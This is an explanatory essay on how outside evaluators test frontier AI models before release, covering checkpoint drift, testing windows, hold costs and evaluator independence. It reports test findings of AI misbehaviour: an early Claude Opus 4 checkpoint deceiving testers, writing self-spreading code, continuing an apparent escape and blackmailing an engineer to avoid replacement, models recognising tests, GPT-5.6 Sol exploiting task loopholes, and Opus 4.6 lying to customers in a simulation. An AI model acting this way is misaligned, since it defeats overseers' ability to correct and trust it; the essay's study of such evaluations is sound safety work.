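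A schedule needs a rule for when a new model must be assessed before the next scheduled date. Each assessment could define which later models it covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic did this in 2025, when it argued that its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope. The February 2026 argument used a simpler limit, covering Opus 4.6 and anything less capable, which clearly excluded Mythos Preview.

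A threshold based on ability can miss behavioural faults such as flattery, so a better rule would also require a new assessment when the developer adds a new reward signal or weakens a safeguard. It would cover unreleased models that the company has used internally for more than a month or so, if they are much more capable than anything on sale.

The rule should compare each new model with the last one outsiders assessed, not the last one the developer released. Suppose a gain of five points on some index triggers a review, and a developer releases four updates that each gain three. None triggers a review when compared with the model before it, yet the last is 12 points above the model the assessors examined. If each update were compared with the assessed model, the second would trigger a review, because it is six points higher.

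A review that starts this way would face the same difficulties as any other pre-release test, including late changes to the release candidate. But it would apply to fewer models, and assessors who already knew the company could probably work faster.

### What developers' own policies provide

According to METR, many developers' safety policies in early 2025 focused on testing before release, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic has since moved towards assessing risk on a schedule. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* described the company's 2025 pilot as practice for possible future obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic followed it with risk reports in February and August 2026, the second of which covers February to July.

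A security blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the four risk ratings got worse, though neither rose above "low". Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons worsened because Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to detect dangerous requests.

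A gap that long would have lasted through several model launches, and a regular review of the whole company should catch that kind of fault. But the blogger calls the rating change retroactive, which suggests that the February report had missed the gap too.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, can request an outside review of the risk report. It hadn't requested one for the August edition when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and he thought it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed two sections anyway, publishing its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and of the automated research section on 5 November, roughly ten and twelve weeks after the report came out. METR had data on newer internal models, so its review of automated research was more up to date than the report.

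## Whether results on an earlier checkpoint hold for the released model

Assessors who visit a company twice a year have to assume that their findings about one model are evidence about the next. Evaluators who test a release candidate a few weeks before launch make a smaller assumption of the same kind, because the developer may train that candidate further or release a different one. Developers tend to think the assumption is safe because late checkpoints differ little. Critics reply that late training often changes the behaviour the evaluators were testing.

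### What OpenAI and its critics disagree about

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relays a *Financial Times* report from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The full article, which Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025) reproduces, also reported that OpenAI had run safety tests on earlier checkpoints, then updated the models to improve them, and had referred to "near-final" versions in its safety reports. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to release a model other than the one evaluated. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched, but the reply, as reported, included no figures.

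OpenAI had made the argument in more detail in its system card for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Under the heading *Scope of testing*, the card lists a near-final checkpoint and a release version from 5 December 2024. Both had the same base model, but further post-training made the release version better at following instructions and formatting its answers. OpenAI judged that its earlier tests for frontier risks still applied, but it ran other tests, including its standard safety tests, on the release version.

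This is a reasonable way to divide the work. Two weeks of training on answer formatting probably won't teach a model virology, and small differences between checkpoints don't matter when the safety margin is wide. If a checkpoint scores 20% on a test where the danger starts at 60%, the released model is very unlikely to reach 60%.

The critics' best reply is that a developer keeps training because it wants to change something, and only the developer can see what else changed. OpenAI, for example, thought the GPT-4o update that flattered users was too subtle to announce in advance. OpenAI also had both versions, so it could have tested the claim that they were "basically identical" by running the same tests on each and publishing both sets of scores.

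The *Financial Times* described a case with a much larger gap between the tested model and the released ones. OpenAI had committed to retraining its models for misuse, for example on specialised virology data, to see how dangerous they could become, but had done so only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that o3-mini's safety report mentions a retrained GPT-4o solving one biological task, but gives no such result for a newer model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that companies could be underestimating their models' worst risks.

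OpenAI answered that there was no agreed way to do such retraining and that it was confident in its methods. Someone could accept OpenAI's view of near-final checkpoints and still reject this answer, because it applies a result from a weaker model to a stronger one.

### How much behaviour changes between versions

The clearest case of an outside test on an early checkpoint is Apollo Research's test of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic had hired Apollo to look for blind spots in Anthropic's own assessment. In scenarios that encouraged strategic reasoning, the checkpoint deceived people more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-spreading programs, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. It sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo questioned it.

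Apollo didn't think this version was capable of causing a catastrophe, and judged that all of these attempts would probably have failed in practice. It still advised against deploying this version, publicly or internally.

Anthropic found the result highly concerning and had seen much the same thing in its own tests. It attributed most of the problem to the model obeying the system prompt too readily. Early candidates would plan terrorist attacks when instructed to in the system prompt. Part of the cause was that Anthropic had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. It restored the dataset, made several other changes, and judged the final model about as cautious as its predecessors.

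Anthropic checked this fix itself, using an automated audit tool on scenarios similar to Apollo's, among other tests. It concluded that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market, but acknowledges in the card that it has no results from Apollo's own tests on the final model. The US and UK government institutes also tested Opus 4 before release, but they looked at weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously, and the card doesn't specify which checkpoint they had. Readers therefore have only Anthropic's assurance that Apollo's warning about the earlier version doesn't apply to the released one.

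Critics objected that the card reports no outside audit of the final version for this kind of behaviour. When auditors find a fault in an ordinary computer system, they normally test it again after the repair to check that the fault has gone and that the repair hasn't caused another. A second audit would have been especially useful here because an obvious fault can hide subtler ones. If a model obeys almost any harmful system prompt, testers will find so much bad behaviour that they will struggle to pick out the cases with a different cause, and Anthropic itself says there were some.

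In Anthropic's defence, it published Apollo's unfavourable summary when it could have withheld it, and the scenarios were artificial. Most included an instruction to pursue some goal "at any cost", which few real customers would give. The stakes were also fairly low if Apollo was right about what the model could do. These are good reasons to think that the release did little harm, but they aren't evidence of how the final model would have done in Apollo's tests.

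Other results from the same model are mixed:

- **Faults that faded.** The earliest checkpoints claimed all sorts of goals, including ending human civilisation. The final model usually claimed only harmless ones.
- **Faults that persisted.** If the model found itself apparently partway through an escape from Anthropic's servers, it generally carried on. Anthropic added training against this only very late, and the fault was still largely present at release.
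- **Good results that held throughout.** None of the checkpoints Anthropic tested showed significant signs of sandbagging or of coherent hidden goals.

So a late fix may work, as the one for obedience apparently did, or it may leave most of the problem in place. Nobody could have predicted which from the training plan alone.

The evidence on Claude Mythos Preview is harder to use, because its system card presents incidents involving early internal versions alongside test results for the final one. Anthropic calls the final model its best-aligned to date by essentially all available measures, but warns that its rare lapses can be very concerning because the model is so capable. The final model may well be better aligned than the early versions, but someone would have to run the same tests on both to measure the improvement.

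The first version that staff could use widely had passed the 24-hour internal review. In the card's introduction, Anthropic doesn't say whether that version was among those that later misbehaved. The answer changes the lesson for evaluators, because either the review was too weak or its result was sound but didn't hold for the next version.

A model's behaviour can improve in one respect and worsen in another. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but more deceptive. An evaluator who rechecked only laziness would have reported an improvement, though two successive models probably differ much more than two late checkpoints do.

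### Whether abilities carry over better

Abilities are plausibly more stable than behavior. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, which late training doesn't repeat, whereas a small dataset can change how it behaves. Leaving out one dataset contributed to the trouble with Opus 4. But post-training also teaches skills, especially in programming and in long tasks with tools, which are among the abilities that worry evaluators most.

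The most dramatic change in a published score seems to be evidence that results on an earlier checkpoint do not hold for the released model. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark of visual puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI released a model called o3 the following April. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports the preview's scores, and The Decoder reports the released model's.

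| Version of o3 | Computing effort | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | Low | 75.7% |
| Preview, December 2024 | High (172 times as much) | 87.5% |
| Released model, April 2025 | Low | 41% |
| Released model, April 2025 | Medium | 53% |

Chance can't explain a gap this wide, since two equal models would seldom differ by more than about 14 points even on a set of only 100 puzzles. But ARC Prize reports that OpenAI confirmed the two were different models, so the preview wasn't a late checkpoint that needed only minor changes. The preview had also been trained on the benchmark's public practice puzzles and used close to the maximum available computing power. "Low" effort may not mean the same thing for both models.

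The o3 case is therefore poor evidence about the last two weeks before a launch. It is another reason not to trust a product name, since someone who read in December that "o3" scored 76% would have badly misjudged the released o3. For a safety test this error was harmless, because the released model was weaker than the one tested. An evaluator would worry more about a released model that was stronger.

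Claude Opus 4 is more relevant, because Anthropic ran nearly all its tests for catastrophic risks on several checkpoints of the same model. Some scored higher on questions about biological and other weapons, and others on cyberattacks or autonomous work. The checkpoints may therefore have differed in dangerous abilities. But Anthropic's account of the process doesn't give the size of the differences in scores, and with several checkpoints and subjects, chance alone would put different checkpoints on top in different subjects.

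Anthropic sensibly handled the variation by compiling the scores of all the checkpoints into one report for its decision-makers. Suppose one checkpoint scores 62% in biology and 40% in cyber, and another scores 55% and 47%. Decision-makers who go by the highest score in each subject would assess an imaginary model with 62% and 47%, which is at least as strong as either real one. Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result, which in this case leads to more caution. But these scores would still understate the final model's abilities if the last round of training made it stronger than every checkpoint tested, so the developer still has to test the final checkpoint.

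This method is much less useful for behaviour. If a developer judged every model by the worst thing any early checkpoint had done, fixing a problem would never count in a model's favour, and Opus 4 would not have been released.

SecureBio, an outside evaluator, could have directly compared two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. It had access to both from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off, but ran its scored tests only on the later one. That checkpoint scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any of the human experts who had taken it, and 64.7% on a test about especially dangerous pathogens.

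Three SecureBio specialists compared the two checkpoints by questioning them about risky biology for about 22 hours in total. Both checkpoints usually recognised dangerous requests and gave only general advice, and both reasoned well about research. A harmless-sounding explanation sometimes weakened either one's refusals. The specialists noticed no major difference between the two, which mildly supports OpenAI's view that late versions are much alike. But such conversations would probably not reveal a five-point change in a score or a doubling in the rate of a rare lapse. Both checkpoints also came before the release, so the comparison doesn't cover any later training.

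A model's habits, such as how often it refuses, also affect its measured abilities. In the GPT-5.5 tests, for example, the later checkpoint refused 0.1% of the questions on dangerous pathogens, while GPT-5.4 had refused 35%. A model that gets 65% right when it answers but refuses 35% of the questions will score about 42% if refusals count as wrong. Training a model to refuse more in the last week before release can therefore lower its score by 23 points without any loss of knowledge. On some of SecureBio's longer tasks, the checkpoint announced a refusal but then completed part of the work, so evaluators can't always tell how to correct for refusals.

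These cases weakly support the idea that abilities carry over to the released model better than behaviour does. The argument for it rests mostly on how training works. It is fairly convincing for factual knowledge, if the model seldom refuses or the evaluator uses a helpful-only version. It is weaker for long tasks that a model carries out alone, because late training can add skill there. The published cases also overrepresent changes in behaviour, because developers tend to describe such changes when explaining a fix and seldom publish ability scores for discarded checkpoints.

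### Broad tests early and a confirming test at the end

Evaluators can run broad tests on an early release candidate, then use the last few days for a short confirming test on the final weights. If the results agree, evaluators have some reason to apply the broad findings to the released model.

The confirming test should repeat a sample of the earlier tasks with the same instructions, tools and scoring rules. Otherwise the evaluators can't tell a change in the model from a change in the test. The confirming test should also repeat every scenario in which the early checkpoint behaved badly, and add a few new scenarios aimed at whatever the developer has changed since. To design those, the evaluators need the developer to tell them what it changed.

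Evaluators can compare two checkpoints much more precisely by giving both the same tasks. Suppose each checkpoint solves about half of 400 tasks. If each got a different set of 400, the difference between their scores would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If both get the same 400, and both succeed or both fail on 90% of them, the margin shrinks to about three points. A confirming test of this size would reveal a large jump in ability, but it couldn't show which side of a danger threshold a model is on if its score is very close to the threshold.

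The method also works well for a common fault. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Opus 4 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that the engineer was having an affair. The model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement, and it chose blackmail in 84% of runs. At that rate, the chance that five runs would all miss the fault is about 1 in 10,000.

Apollo's retest of Opus 4 could therefore have been short. Suppose its scenarios had produced deception in 30% of runs before the repair. In 50 runs on the final model, Apollo would have expected about 15 cases of deception if the repair had failed, and one if the repair had cut the rate to 2%. A test that small could have shown the public whether Apollo's main warning still applied, though it can't show that a model is honest.

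### How many clean trials it takes to rule out a rare fault

A short test can miss rare faults. If a model fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, an evaluator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

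| Clean trials | Failure rate ruled out, at 95% confidence | Chance that a model failing once in 1,000 trials passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 90% |
| 300 | Above 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 5% |

If a model doesn't fail in 300 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. With one failure in 300 trials, the rate could be as high as about 1.6%. If customers put the model in the relevant situation a million times a day, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 10,000 failures a day.

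Running 3,000 trials is manageable for short questions with automatic scoring but a serious burden for long tasks. If each trial takes eight hours and the evaluators can run 100 at once, the trials take ten days of continuous running. If somebody has to read the transcripts, that takes 250 hours at five minutes each.

Evaluators can pool results from an early checkpoint with results from the final model only if both fail at the same rate. Suppose they run 3,000 trials on the early checkpoint and 300 on the final model, and see no failures. The 300 trials alone put the final model's failure rate below about 1%. Pooling all 3,300 would lower that bound to about 0.09%, but this assumes that the failure rate didn't change between checkpoints, which is what the evaluators wanted to find out. The 300 late trials are too few to check this. If late training introduced a fault that occurs once in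 1,000 trials, 300 trials would still show no failures from it about three times in four.

Repeating the same scenarios can also create false confidence. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 scenarios and runs each ten times. If one scenario in 100 makes the model misbehave, there is a 74% chance that the test includes no such scenario, and running the same 30 more often doesn't change that. The bound applies only to situations like the ones in the test, so the variety of scenarios matters as much as the number of trials.

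A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. Opus 4's written reasoning sometimes mentioned that it was in a test. Some faults also appear only in tasks that nobody thought to test. After unexpected failures by a model that could work alone for long periods, OpenAI concluded in 2026 that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It used the failures to write new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited access. A confirming test that used only the earlier tasks would have had the same gaps as the tests that missed those failures.

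### The data that would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree about something that developers can measure. For each new model, a developer could run the same tests on the last few checkpoints and the released version, then publish all the scores, the number of trials and a rough description of the training in between. Anthropic already did most of this work for Opus 4 when it repeated nearly all its evaluations for catastrophic risk on each checkpoint. OpenAI could do the same at the stages it already distinguishes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which describes separate measures for research, internal use and public release.

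The comparison would be more credible if outside evaluators ran it, and this wouldn't require delaying a launch. If the developer kept the tested checkpoint available after the release, evaluators could run the full set of tests on both versions without a deadline. The developer could wait to tell them which version was which until they had finished scoring. Had SecureBio done this with GPT-5.5, it could have measured how similar the two versions were, whereas its specialists could only describe the similarity.

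The study would need many trials, because a change in a rare behaviour is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a fault's rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, evaluators need about 2,300 trials on each version. The study would also need many models. Even if no late change altered a safety verdict in 20 releases, the chance of one doing so in the next release could still be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three.

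The results should separate factual knowledge, long autonomous tasks and behaviour, as well as different kinds of late training, since a single average could hide large differences. If scores barely changed after work on formatting but changed a lot after a change to the reward signals, evaluators could accept old results after formatting work and insist on new tests after reward changes. This would be more useful than settling the debate for either side, because it would help a team with three days left decide which tests to run.

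## How long testing takes and what waiting costs

Outside evaluators have sometimes had as little as three working days with a leading model before its release. Supporters of a hold period want them to have about 20. Developers object to waiting because a competitor may overtake a new model within weeks. The strength of that objection depends on what evaluators would do with the extra time and how much of their work they could finish before the developer chooses its final model.

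### Access windows in 2025 and 2026

Developers don't report access windows in a standard form. Most rows below are second-hand, from miclchen's list of quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. The Opus 4.6 rows for UK AISI and Apollo Research come directly from Anthropic's system card, and the Opus 5.5 row comes from METR's summary. A dash marks a detail missing from miclchen's list.

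| Model and release date | Evaluator | Version tested | Time for access or testing | First access to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Earlier checkpoint | 7 days | — |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | — | 15 days or three weeks | — |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | First checkpoint on 10 July | Three weeks | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Early checkpoint | Less than a week | 7 days |
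| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | First checkpoint on 4 November | Two weeks | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | — | 8 days | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | — | One week | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Early checkpoint | 3 working days | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | — | One week | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Two checkpoints, the first of them early | — | 12 days and 10 days |
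| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints | 8 days | — |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | METR | Pre-release version | 10 business days | At least 14 days |

An evaluator that gets access seven days before a launch may have less than seven days to test, because it has to report its results in time for the developer to use them. For o3, OpenAI reported 15 days and METR reported three weeks, which agree only if OpenAI was counting working days. The list also leaves out every evaluation whose length nobody disclosed, and those may have been shorter or longer.

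Only the testing window for GPT-5 comes close to the 20 business days that the European Code gives as an example. Exactly 20 business days passed between METR's first access and the eve of the launch, but METR delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and the checkpoint it received on 10 July was only the first. The windows show no clear trend over time. METR had o1-preview for six days in September 2024, the later window for GPT-4.5 was seven days, and the window for Opus 5.5 was longer than both.

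The longest testing windows are the hardest to verify. The Future of Life Institute compared developers partly using a survey they filled in themselves. Google DeepMind reported that an evaluator had continuous access to Gemini 2.5 Pro for more than three weeks and at most five. xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4, and said it released the same version that went through its final round of safety tests. If so, xAI gave its evaluators almost everything that supporters of a hold want. But neither company named its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them to confirm this. The institute found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4.

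Even less is known about the testing of some newer models. As of 20 November 2026, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* listed no evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or of any model from Google, Meta or xAI, though other organisations may have tested them. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR (2026) describes the access it received but not how long it lasted.

### Claude Opus 4.6: two short tests with different results

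UK AISI spent its three working days testing whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it internally. According to Anthropic's system card, the institute compared an early checkpoint with Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 and found no sabotage by the new model. The new model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with about 60% for the two older models.

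UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model, so even a very short test can lead to a statement about the released model. Anthropic doesn't describe how the institute checked this. Apollo's test of an early version of Claude Opus 4 lacked this kind of follow-up.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that three working days allow only limited automated tests. UK AISI's own caveats partly support him. It tried only a small number of scenarios, and could have missed research sabotage that the model attempts very rarely or only when confident of not being caught. The model could also often tell a test from real use, choosing correctly 80% of the time when asked which of two conversations was the test, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. UK AISI could still produce useful comparisons in three days because it already had a set of tasks and results for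 two older models.

Apollo received an early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January. It had at most eight business days with the second checkpoint before the launch. miclchen reports that Apollo has indicated its real testing window was shorter than the dates suggest.

Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment. But the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, so it might have behaved well for that reason. Apollo concluded that it would learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model.

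This was a sensible decision, because a clean but uninformative result in a system card would have looked like an endorsement. UK AISI, by contrast, found that the model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from about 11% for the older models. The two findings are compatible because the evaluators used different scenarios, and some scenarios look more artificial than others. An evaluator whose existing tests don't suit a new model may learn almost nothing in a short testing period.

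More time might have helped Apollo, though nobody knows how much it needed. A window of 20 business days starting on 26 January would have ended on 20 February, 15 days after the actual release. If designing new scenarios takes two months, that window would still have been too short. Apollo might have gained more from receiving, in December, a checkpoint that showed the same behavior, because it could then have designed the scenarios without delaying the release.

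### Claude Opus 5.5: ten business days for one subject

METR had much longer to test Claude Opus 5.5, with ten business days of access through Anthropic's programming interface (METR, 2026). It used this access to run five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether using the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

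METR still called the evaluation preliminary. It didn't try to verify whether the model had crossed any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it didn't assess the model for particular alignment properties. Anthropic concluded in its system card that Opus 5.5 was still far from being able to substitute for its research staff, and that external testing was consistent with this.

Ten business days were enough for a useful but provisional answer about one kind of risk. An evaluator that also wanted to test for deception or try to break the model's safeguards would have needed more time or more people. Developers can cover more subjects in the same period by using several evaluators at once. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), a second organisation, Frontier Design, also tested the model before release.

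### What fills the time

An evaluator first has to connect the model to a harness, the software that lets it run commands and see the results. The choice of harness affects the score. When Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the model scored 57.5% in one harness and 64.7% in OpenAI's own. An evaluator with time to try only the first harness would underestimate the model.

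Measuring a model's full ability takes longer, because the evaluator has to search for the prompts, tools and settings that suit it. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental setup as with the standard one. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, the model scored 62.7% at its "high" effort setting and 59.5% at "max", and an evaluator would have had to try both to learn that the lower setting did better.

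Then somebody has to read what the model did. Andon Labs, which runs a simulated vending-machine business as a test, found that Opus 4.6 earned more than any earlier model, and also that it had proposed price-fixing to competitors and lied to customers about refunds. The test is officially scored on the final bank balance, which would not have shown either behavior. But reading is slow. Anthropic ran 89 Terminal-Bench tasks 15 times each, for 1,335 attempts. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need about 14 working days to read them all, so evaluators usually have software pick out the suspicious ones.

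Tests also break, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited loopholes in the tasks it was given. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff relied heavily on Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. Anthropic admits that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tests meant to measure it. It didn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but warned that hurried teams may accept code they don't fully understand, which a longer window would give them time to check.

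Designing new tests may be taking up a growing share of the work. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, one of Anthropic's cyber tests, so the test could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Evaluators need harder tasks, which usually take longer to write, run and score.

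Writing and review come last. Anthropic planned to publish its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 shortly after releasing the model. METR (2026) reviewed a version dated 11 February and a revised one that it received on 3 March, and published both reviews on 12 March, five weeks after the release. Reviewing a long safety argument takes much more work than writing a page for a system card, but the developer needs time to check even a short summary for confidential information.

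### Which parts can start early

Evaluators could do much of this before the final model exists if the developer gave them an earlier checkpoint that behaves roughly the same way.

| Work | On an earlier checkpoint | On the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting tools | Nearly all of it | A quick check that everything still runs |
| Writing and repairing tests | Most of it | Closing loopholes that only the final model finds |
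| Drawing out full ability | A broad search for good prompts and settings | Trying the best few again |
| Running tests and reading transcripts | A full practice run, for comparison | The runs that support the published claim |
| Writing and review | Methods, and agreement on what is confidential | Results and conclusions |

An evaluator can also prepare part of its argument about risk in advance. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research, or from models copying themselves and operating on their own. Three months later, METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was such an incremental improvement, with no changes to its design or training incentives that seemed critical for risk. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes, which was on trend. The evaluation took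 two weeks, compared with three for GPT-5. This approach depends on the developer honestly reporting what it changed, and it wouldn't work for a model that was very different from the last one.

Deeper access might save time too. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits by training small neural networks to do the auditor's job. They varied the networks' size, how much of the target model the networks could see and how many queries they could make. To some extent, more of one resource could make up for less of another. When the task was to detect lies by four large language models, seeing one layer of a model's internal calculations was crucial, while extra queries and computing power helped only modestly.

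An evaluator with three days can make fewer queries than one with 20, and access to the model's internals might partly make up for that. But Goyal and colleagues didn't include time as a resource, and their simulated auditors had labelled examples of lies to learn from. An evaluator looking for a new kind of deception would have none. Developers would also need to set up the deeper access before the three days began, or the evaluator would spend them waiting.

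### What a hold costs a single developer

If a developer chooses its final model two days before the planned launch, a hold of 10 business days (14 calendar days) delays the launch by 12 days, and a hold of 20 business days (28 calendar days) delays it by 26.

The research group Epoch AI, whose capabilities index METR used to study Anthropic's progress, found that a lead on the index lasted a median of about seven weeks. If a competitor is going to overtake the new model seven weeks after its planned launch, the shorter hold uses up about a quarter of that lead and the longer one just over half. Half of leads are shorter than that, and a developer whose lead would have lasted only three weeks would lose all of it to the longer hold, because the competitor would launch first.

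Losing first place on an index is a serious cost, but it isn't the same as losing sales. Many customers don't switch whenever the ranking changes, and the developer can keep selling its old model during the hold. It loses only the extra income the new model would have brought in. If that is $5 million a day, a 26-day delay costs $130 million. The delays also don't add up from one release to the next, because the developer can keep training its next model during the hold. If every release were held, customers would get each model about 26 days late, but the lag wouldn't grow.

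Outside evaluations also take up developers' staff time. Charnock and colleagues note that employees have to oversee the evaluations, and that the people with the right experience may be too busy. Longer evaluations use more of their time and can clash with the release schedule. The paper suggests appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and following common standards, so that companies spend less time negotiating terms. These measures would mostly reduce paperwork, and engineers would still have to explain why a test keeps crashing.

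Waiting can also be bad for safety. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 much less likely than its recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits set for it. If this is right, a hold would have left customers using a riskier model for several more weeks. But a new model is seldom safer in every way. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. An outside test during a hold could help establish whether the improvements outweighed the lower refusal rate.

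A hold shorter than 20 days can still be useful. The prepared team in the earlier example needed four business days with the final model. If the developer chose that model two days before launch, the testing would delay the release by two to four calendar days, depending on whether a weekend fell in that period. That is less than a tenth of a seven-week lead, and a developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't accept such a delay.

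### What changes if every competitor has to wait

The argument about competition is strongest against a hold that only one company adopts. If company A is ready on day 0 and company B overtakes it on day 49, a delay of 26 days cuts A's lead to 23 days. But if B also has to wait 26 days, it overtakes A on day 75, and A still leads for 49 days. Customers get each new model later, and both companies earn the extra income later, but neither company's lead gets shorter.

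This works only if the delays are about equal. A company that chooses its final model early enough will have no delay, while one that chooses at the last minute will be delayed the full 26 days. That gives companies a reason to choose earlier, which is partly what supporters of a hold want. It also gives them a reason to claim they have chosen when they are still making changes, so evaluators would need a way to verify that the weights stayed the same.

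If a hold applied only to the most capable models, a competitor just below the threshold could launch immediately and shorten the leading company's advantage. So could a competitor operating where the rule didn't apply. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of external testing for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which suggests that a voluntary arrangement among American companies would leave out some of their competitors. A law could cover every model sold in a large market, whoever made it, but developers could still release a model elsewhere first.

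Evaluators would also need enough people. If four developers each released five major updates a year and each update needed 20 business days of testing, a single kind of test would take 400 team-days a year, or nearly two full-time teams. The field is small. METR lists six evaluations in partnership with developers in 2025 and two in 2026 up to 20 November, though in 2026 it also carried out large assessments of whole companies. If a law required a hold before there were enough evaluators, finished models might wait in a queue, and the delay would depend on the evaluators' schedules as well as the length of the hold.

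### What would settle the dispute

Without delaying any launch, evaluators could measure how much the later days of a long test contribute. They would keep testing the same checkpoint after its release until they had spent 20 business days on it in total, and record the day of each serious finding. If they made 40 serious findings across many models and only four came after the tenth day, the later days would account for about 10% of the findings, with a plausible range of 3% to 24%. If they also recorded the hours spent on each kind of work, they could see how much of it they could have done on an earlier checkpoint.

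For each model, developers would need to publish when each evaluator first got access, received the final weights, and reported its results, and when the company made its release decision.

The cost of waiting is harder for outsiders to measure, because only the companies know how a delay affects their sales. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 kept most customers waiting for 13 days, almost exactly as long as a hold of 10 business days would in the example above. OpenAI could report how many customers moved to a competitor in that time and how many later came back. If few left, the main objection to a hold of that length would be the staff time it takes. If many left and didn't return, developers would have good reason to refuse a hold unless their competitors had to accept one too.

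## Whether evaluators inside a company can stay independent

Evaluators who have followed a model through training may need only a few days with the final version, so the developer has a much shorter wait. But to follow the training, they have to learn which methods worked, what the newest unreleased models can do, and which of them the company plans to sell. Competitors would pay a great deal for this information, so the company has a good reason to check reports before publication and remove some of it. It could also remove findings that are merely embarrassing, and readers can't easily tell which kind of material was removed.

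### What the companies asked for in October 2026

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside would take trade secrets to rivals. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

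Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

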